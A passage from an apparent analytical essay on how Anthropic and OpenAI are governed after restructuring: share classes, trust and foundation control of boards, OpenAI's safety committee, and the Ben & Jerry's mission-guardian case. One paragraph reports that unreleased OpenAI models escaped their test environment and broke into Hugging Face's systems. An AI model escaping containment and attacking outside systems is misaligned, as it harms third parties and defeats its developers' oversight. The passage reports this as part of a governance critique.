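| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
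| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Even if every Class A share opposed the founders' Class F share, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce their percentage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

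Class N keeps the largest business partners out of the general vote too. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before the banks' extra shares slightly diluted both stakes. Together they held more than a quarter of the company's stock but had no ordinary vote. Their shares generally become voting Class A shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A partner without votes may still have leverage, because suppliers also have contractual rights. Zinner gives the example of conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their financing.

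Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also placed about 5% of its stock, again as Class N, in its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund may support charities or the company's mission in other ways, but it has no ordinary vote either.

Class E shares matter more for changes to the structure itself than for the general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as carrying a vote on specified protections. Rijo reports that employees lose the shares if they join a competitor.

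### How the founders vote their share

The seven co-founders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, own Class F through a company called Founder LLC. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company when The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described the plan. Without special votes, the co-founders could not have outvoted the other shareholders.

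A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, a proposal backed by 60% of the Class A vote would then receive 60% of the total. The founders also vote as Class A holders, with about 240 million shares each, but together they hold only around a tenth of the company. A deadlock among them would give other shareholders a real say.

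Class F lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%. If three remain, two of them could direct a majority of the general vote.

According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away as much as 98% of their stock and still stay in the company that holds the share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Gifts that large would shift votes to the recipients in an ordinary company, but Anthropic's founders can make them and keep their control. Two charities have also given Dario Amodei the irrevocable right to vote their Anthropic shares.

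### The board after the offering

Under the final prospectus (Form 424B4), the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Since Class F decides the general vote, the founders and the Trust can together choose the entire board. Public shareholders can't elect a director unless the founders fail to agree.

According to Zinner's diagram of the board, one of the four seats the Trust fills needs an additional approval, but the diagram does not show whose. If the founders or the existing board must give it, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. Approval by somebody outside management would constrain the Trust less.

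loops had raised a related concern before the offering. The Trust appeared to be party to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published, and such an agreement might have required it to elect certain kinds of director. A right to choose directors can look complete in the charter and still be subject to promises in another contract.

The board will change again if Class F lapses. Class A shareholders would then decide the general vote, and the directors would divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Many companies once used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. As KSL notes, large US companies have mostly moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has chosen staggered terms, which reduce that responsiveness, for the period when the founders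 can no longer outvote public shareholders.

### What the Trust may not do

According to Popular AI, Anthropic's registration statement says the Trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. The trustees don't approve individual products or decide which requests the company's models should refuse. The board supervises the executives who make those decisions, and the trustees influence the decisions mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

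In 2023 Anthropic said only that it expected the Trust to stay out of daily decisions and "ordinary commercial strategy". The later limit appears wider, because it covers strategy in general. Some of the decisions that most affect the mission are strategic, such as how quickly to develop more capable models. A trustee who thought the company was moving too fast could tell the board so, but could not set a slower pace.

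Anthropic states in the registration statement that, apart from electing and removing directors, the Trust's Class T stock carries no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trustees cannot vote on a shareholder proposal or help elect the other three directors.

The company has also planned for Class T passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This is a modest safeguard, because a hostile holder could elect directors who formally complied with those provisions but gave the mission very little weight.

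### Protection from shareholders, or a second centre of power

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing a special class of stock to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. By September the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the stock, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

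In its defence, the company says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike a private company, which can choose its investors, a listed one has to accept whoever buys its shares. Some buyers may want faster releases or higher profits, and they can put forward proposals or campaign for seats on the board. The founders can defeat those proposals, but the Trust can't vote on them.

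Founder control also protects the Trust's narrow majority. Without Class F, public investors could win the three seats that the Trust does not fill, and their directors would then need to persuade only one of the Trust's four directors to form a majority. With Class F, outside investors can win those three seats only if the founders allow it or cannot agree.

Special votes for founders are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes had outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns may reassure investors, but they are not evidence that founders keep to a public mission, because most of those companies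 did not have one.

Critics object that the founders, who now choose three directors, need the support of only one of the Trust's four to form a majority. Several founders also run the company, so they control much of what directors learn about it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the Trust would help give the company's leadership the right incentives, but Class F gives some of those leaders more power.

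The founders also have a financial stake. A founder with 240 million shares would hold about $20 billion at the offering price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80% of them. The founders' pledges make it less likely that personal wealth drives their decisions, but Anthropic's case for the Trust was that people with no stake should choose most of the board. If that argument is right, the founders are poor substitutes for trustees, even if they are sincere.

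Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority in a small group whose judgements on safety and acceptable uses may shape Anthropic's products for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely. Class F elects only a minority of the board, so his conclusion also depends on the claim that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

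The two groups may well agree most of the time, in which case the founders would make it harder for investors to pressure the Trust's directors. But in a dispute over the founders' own conduct, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive only if all four seats were filled and nobody changed sides. The founders who remained in Founder LLC would still have their 50.1% and could keep electing directors who opposed the decision.

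Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he considers it better suited to good governance than to AI safety. "Run" is a strong word, because the Trust has no authority over management or strategy. The trustees would still elect most of the board, but public shareholders could fill the other three seats once the founders no longer had the votes to prevent it.

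## The case for control by a charity under state supervision: the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it also owns a large part of the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation on the public's behalf.

### Why a charity

The argument for this model starts with the fact that a charity's directors owe a duty to the people it is supposed to benefit, unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI on the terms of its restructuring, states that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. If those directors choose the company's board, the people deciding who runs the business have a legal duty to the mission.

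The OpenAI Foundation is supervised by a state official whom it does not choose and cannot dismiss, a check that a private trust lacks. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that this official, the attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI also says that its new structure lets it raise capital and keep skilled staff, while the Foundation's shares tie the charity's resources to the value the company creates. On this view, commercial success funds both the charity's work and research.

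OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to make grants while the company ran itself. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI dropped the plan in early May, after the two attorneys general pressed it to do so. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

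### OpenAI's Class N share

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation's power over the board comes from OpenAI's Class N share, not from the ordinary shares that make up this stake. OpenAI's Class N share is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares.

OpenAI's Class N share gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's Trust fills four of seven seats. The Foundation can also remove any director, but the memorandum does not describe this right as "sole". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who had opposed the original plan, explains why by citing the company's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the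 Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

With the stakes held in October 2025 and one vote per share, shareholders would have struggled to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep. They would have needed about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation didn't own. That would have required Microsoft's 27%, since employees and other investors together held only 47%. Even if the shareholders had removed the director, the Foundation would have chosen the replacement. Still, a director who expects to face such a vote has some reason not to antagonise investors.

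Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares, a 26% stake, and still control the board, because that control comes from a separate Class N share. However, the Foundation could then no longer use ordinary shares to help block the removal of a director, and a vote by two-thirds of the other shareholders would be enough to remove one.

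Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds Class N stock, and only its own board can decide to give that stock up. While it holds the stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the company's governance guidelines;
- change the part of the charter that states the mission;
- merge or sell the company, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
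- create new stock that votes on the election of directors, with exceptions for another class, Class B;
- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These approvals protect the Foundation's position more than they let it direct the business. The Foundation cannot veto a commercial contract or a budget, whereas ICANN's Empowered Community can veto a budget. Not For Private Gain calls this a significant downgrade from the earlier structure, in which the nonprofit managed the for-profit company directly. The nonprofit had also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI built it, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. The restructuring ended both arrangements.

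### What OpenAI promised the two states

California's memorandum is a contract between the attorney general and the Foundation, and neither side can end it alone. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement a day later saying that she would not object to the restructuring, on nearly the same conditions. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the two documents. Apart from the Foundation's control of the board and the special rules on safety, the main ones are as follows.

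| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Foundation-only directors | The Safety and Security Committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and within a year a second Foundation director must also serve only the Foundation |
| Independent directors | Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be neither employees nor managers, and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement |
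| Support for the charity | OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| Public reporting | OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |
| Meetings | Foundation directors must be available to meet California's attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter |
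| Notice | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes |

Some of these terms are stronger than they look. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what support the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The reporting duty also goes well beyond Delaware's statute, which requires neither annual nor public reports.

Other safeguards are weaker. OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that director's independence. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. OpenAI also agreed to publish its 2018 Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop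 competing with that project and help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise does not legally bind OpenAI Group, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The rule on Foundation-only directors is meant to ensure that someone on the charity's board has no duty to the company's shareholders, since the two boards otherwise overlap almost completely. OpenAI met the one-year deadline in September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, reports that two of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve only the Foundation. These two can raise objections that the other nine might prefer to avoid, but they cannot outvote them.

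The notice rule covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission and any amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. California also requires notice of a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The rule gives the attorney general time to investigate and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not grant a veto, and three weeks is a short time to review the sale of a company this large.

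### Only the mission counts on safety

The most unusual condition is that OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.

Suppose tests show that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and that fixing the problem would take three months. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh three months of lost sales against the danger and release the model anyway. OpenAI Group's directors may not consider the lost sales. They could still approve the release if they honestly believed that the model would help the hospitals' defenders more than the attackers, because the rule only restricts their reasons.

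The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a safety or security question. The rule expressly covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. A decision to release a dangerous model plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether setting the safety team's budget does, or choosing between a cheaper model and one whose reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI Group's directors will normally classify such questions first, and if they call one commercial, they can balance the mission against profit.

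Before the restructuring, the mission came first in every decision. Not For Private Gain criticises the new rule for not explicitly covering other areas where commercial interests and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The wording matters more now that directors must consider only the mission on these questions. But Delaware's attorney general said in 2025 that the mission includes developing and distributing the technology safely, so OpenAI would find it awkward to argue to her for a narrower reading.

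### The committee and the chief executive

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and that board's committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

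Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody designated in his place decides. The committee can stop a model that Altman has approved, but nothing in the memorandum lets it release one he has held back.

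The memorandum is less clear about what happens if the committee does nothing. It refers to authority to halt a release, which implies that the release goes ahead unless the committee acts. But it also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which implies that the release waits until the committee agrees. A rule requiring active approval, like the one for ICANN's Fundamental Bylaws, is much safer when part-time directors review highly technical work.

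OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The best public evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data "prior to final review". This suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee.

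At the time of the restructuring, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal requests for delay described in the testimony are some evidence that it has. But Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so the requests don't show what would happen if Altman resisted one.

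By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the restructuring. The version in force, from April 2025, let the committee review decisions and the board reverse them. But as Not For Private Gain points out, it did not mention the committee's own power to require safeguards or halt a release. It also lacked safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "critical". OpenAI had intended to add these before any model reached that level, but it then judged that its Astra model had critical capabilities in hacking. The committee's judgement matters more for such a model because there are no settled standards for the chief executive to apply. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

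The power to halt releases may also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting their release would not have prevented the attack. The committee also oversees development, so it could presumably have demanded better containment if it had known about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about them.

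### The Foundation's stake in growth

The Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI, which is what Anthropic wanted its own trustees to avoid. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a safety delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost it about $2 billion on paper. In March it had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so even a small fall in OpenAI's share price could cost it more than it gives away in a year.

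The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold. The company was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed, so it would have to be worth at least $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive them. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant encourages the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

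The warrant's terms, as OpenAI describes them, partly address the point about speed. The number of extra shares depends on the share price when the warrant expires after 15 years, so rapid growth in the next year or two earns the Foundation nothing extra unless it lasts. The warrant still rewards risk, because it pays more the further the price rises above the trigger and nothing below it, whether the company falls slightly short or collapses. The Foundation's ordinary shares, however, discourage risk, since they would lose their value in a collapse.

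The broader reply is that the money belongs to a charity. The Foundation's directors may not keep the gains for themselves, and a higher share price means more money for good causes. OpenAI has announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical ways of making society more resilient to AI, but it did not say when the Foundation would spend it. The Foundation has spent slowly so far. The $1 billion it planned to spend was less than 1% of its assets, while the law would require a private foundation to pay out 5%.

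The earlier structure also gave the nonprofit an interest in OpenAI's success. The nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity and a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. The restructuring abolished the caps. The Foundation now has more to spend soon, but it may receive less if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI has not published enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to work out whether the charity gained or lost.

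On safety questions, the law addresses the conflict by requiring the committee to consider only the mission. The ban on weighing shareholders' financial interests covers the Foundation's own shares. But a court could hardly tell whether a member had obeyed. A director might also sincerely believe that $2 billion for medical research would help humanity more than a short delay to a model with a small chance of causing harm. That director would be considering both the mission and the share price, which the rule does not clearly forbid.

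The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares. It would keep control of the board through OpenAI's Class N share and would have cash to give away, but it would give up future gains and votes it might need to protect a director. OpenAI Group would also still need investors' capital, even if the Foundation owned only its Class N share. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies with quite different legal structures all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, because building AI takes so much capital.

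### The delayed public offering

OpenAI has postponed the public offering it filed for in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). As of 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

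Safety may not be OpenAI's only reason to postpone a listing, since weak demand from investors could be reason enough. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when investors showed too little interest. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a financial adviser had found no wealthy client interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

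Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's control when OpenAI Group's shares begin trading. But companies often rewrite their charters before they list, and bankers or large investors may ask for a more conventional board. Any change that materially reduced the rights of OpenAI's Class N share would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the public offering.

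Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups has written to the US securities regulator, want OpenAI to explain the consequences for investors as well. They say no charity has ever taken public a company it controls. People who buy the shares will own part of a business whose safety committee must disregard their financial interests when it decides whether to halt a product.

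## The case against relying on mission guardians

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and both groups can put a mission ahead of what investors want. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people in this position mission guardians. Many critics expect guardians to give in as soon as the mission becomes expensive. Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians may refuse to give in, and damage both the company and the mission. Both objections concern companies with investors, so they have less force against ICANN's Empowered Community.

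### Guardians who give way

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to shed social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning, which starts with a takeover bid.

Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders care about the harm a company does, but only as far as they feel responsible for it. Suppose each share in a company is worth $100 while the company avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A sole owner might refuse, because the pollution would be their own doing. But somebody with one share in a million knows that their choice will hardly affect the result, so they take the extra $10. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins even though most of them would have preferred a clean company.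 Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and start polluting before any bidder appears. Directors also tend to believe that the law requires them to maximise share value, which pushes them towards polluting even when nobody is bidding.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own the company, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Public benefit charters are meant to avoid that situation.

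Hart and Zingales suggested several protections, including charter provisions that commit a company to staying clean, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of all three. But each protection works by taking power from shareholders, and the Harvard chapter argues that much of the pressure at AI companies comes from sources other than shareholders.

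Some of the pressure comes from the need for capital. AI companies have to keep raising money to pay for computing, so investors can influence them even without a vote. Fried and Reiter cite work by Gad Weiss on how venture capitalists who provide money in stages can press a start-up to give safety a lower priority. The need for capital can also lead a company to seek changes to the guardians' own powers. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

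Pay in shares creates a second set of people with an interest in profit. The Harvard chapter calls them "superstakeholders": employees and business partners who are not ordinary investors but have a large stake in the company's future profits. An engineer with valuable shares gains from a higher valuation just as an investor does, and can also leave for a competitor, although theories of corporate governance often describe employees as needing protection from shareholders. Directors can disregard a minority shareholder's vote, but they can't build a model without engineers or computers, a constraint OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

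A guardian who delays a model can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one, so the company may lose customers while the public gains little. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's earlier practice of pausing work on models that it could classify as dangerous. The company said it would end that practice if a competitor released a comparable or better model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company will not slow the development of advanced AI by itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

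An organisation can drift from its mission without anyone breaking its charter. In each decision, directors can conclude that the mission needs a solvent company with good staff and a leading product, and they may be right each time. The drift becomes visible only when someone looks back over many such decisions.

Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, thinks directors need both independence from executives and investors and a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. He says a watertight defence against drift may be possible, but "no corporate planner has come up with one". His best hope is to make safety profitable. That could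 work where a failure harms customers, for instance when a model leaks a bank's data. It works much less well when the harm falls on people who never bought anything, and Anthropic says it created its Trust for those people.

Lévesque compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. All three companies claim that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, but in her view all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". If a company without a mission lock behaves much like two companies that have one, the lock can't have much effect.

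That comparison is limited because the three companies compete with one another, so their similar behaviour may reflect their shared market more than the quality of their guardians. Outsiders also rarely learn when a guardian has prevented a release. Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest looks too strong, given the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. But those delays may not have been costly, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

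Defenders of guardians can also point out that the need for capital varies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, even before the public offering. A company with that much cash could delay releasing a model for several months. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it could not go long without investors' confidence.

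Not all employees put their shares first, either. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI workers complain that their companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. People who sign such a letter might well support a guardian in a dispute, but they evidently don't expect guardians to be enough, because they add that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" will not change those incentives.

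### Guardians whom investors cannot remove

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but their own argument starts from the difficulty of holding guardians to account. Investors can judge an ordinary director by the company's profits, tie the director's pay to the share price and vote for somebody else. There is no comparable measure of whether a company has benefited humanity, so nobody can write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it. If the guardians also choose their own successors, investors can't replace them either. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". They may misjudge what the mission requires or use it to advance their own cause, and nobody can correct them.

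The "Ben & Jerry's risk" is that guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Harm to investors alone doesn't count as failure on this account, since guardians exist to give up some profit when the mission demands it. Fried and Reiter say only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the risk came true at the first two. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety, but he returned and most of them left, followed later by several safety-minded researchers. Anthropic has avoided anything similar, perhaps because it let a large enough majority of shareholders remove its guardians.

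Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon. They worry more about the long run, because nobody can know who will hold the board seats in twenty years. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such a structure should imagine successors "who are not as congenial".

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak. Unilever, a multinational that sells food and household goods, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board as part of the deal. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected one another, and only a majority of them could have one removed.

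The agreement divided power over the company as follows.

| Subject | Who had the power |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members |
| Finances and operations | Unilever and the chief executive it chose |
| Social mission | The board had primary responsibility and worked with the chief executive |
| Brand | The board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
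| Charitable giving | The board |

For two decades Unilever and the independent directors kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission.

The public dispute began over sales in Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream since the late 1980s. His territory included land beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements there, but Zinger continued them. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so he could hardly stop selling in the settlements while selling elsewhere in Israel.

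On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, publicly objected that this promise did not reflect its position.

Many US states have laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger, the licensee whom Ben & Jerry's board wanted to drop, sued, as did Unilever shareholders who said the company had misled them about the risks. A court dismissed the shareholders' case because they had not shown the necessary intent. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by making him the permanent owner of the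 rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever the following month for breaking the 2000 agreement, and they settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to its reasonable consent, and agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective. In 2023 it withheld consent for two groups that support boycotting Israel, and an arbitrator later ruled the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and social media posts and of threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied all of these claims.

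Unilever had by then decided to leave the ice cream business, and in December 2025 it finished transferring Ben & Jerry's and its other ice cream brands to a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the two directors the parent company had appointed were left. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026) quotes Cohen's complaint that Magnum claimed to be "future-proofing" the board while dismantling it.

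The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the new bylaws as part of the 2024 lawsuit. On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of that lawsuit (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, 2026), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

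### Other readings of the case

The independent directors failed to get what they wanted in Israel, but it is harder to say how much they cost Unilever's investors. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period around the announcement, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the drop in its shares to rising commodity prices. They also mention that its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK had angered investors. The lawsuits and the sales by pension funds are better evidence of harm, though much smaller than the headline losses. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration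 connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The case also supports the view that guardians are too weak. The board could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the business and could transfer the Israeli rights to someone else. A board with a secure veto over that transfer might have achieved its aim, at whatever cost to investors. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, argues that the danger is an unchecked parent company and that parents should owe duties to subsidiaries of this kind. Cohen takes a similar view. He told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the dispute was about whether the company would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with".

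The independent directors also turned out to be removable. Magnum removed them within weeks by changing the bylaws, although Fried and Reiter note that the legality of this was disputed and that Unilever had acted for four years as if it had no such option.

Fried and Reiter's argument about vague missions is stronger. They argue that the boycott fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that it was hardly "nonpartisan", as the company's articles required. But the same articles mention eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", so the directors could find support for their reading too. A mission to benefit all of humanity leaves far more room for such disagreement. Sincere guardians at an AI company could easily split over whether a military contract was essential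 to the mission or a betrayal of it.

Three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians fail, and the board at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably well for twenty years before it failed. Fried and Reiter say only that the risk is real and that few companies will copy the model.

### Companies that foundations control

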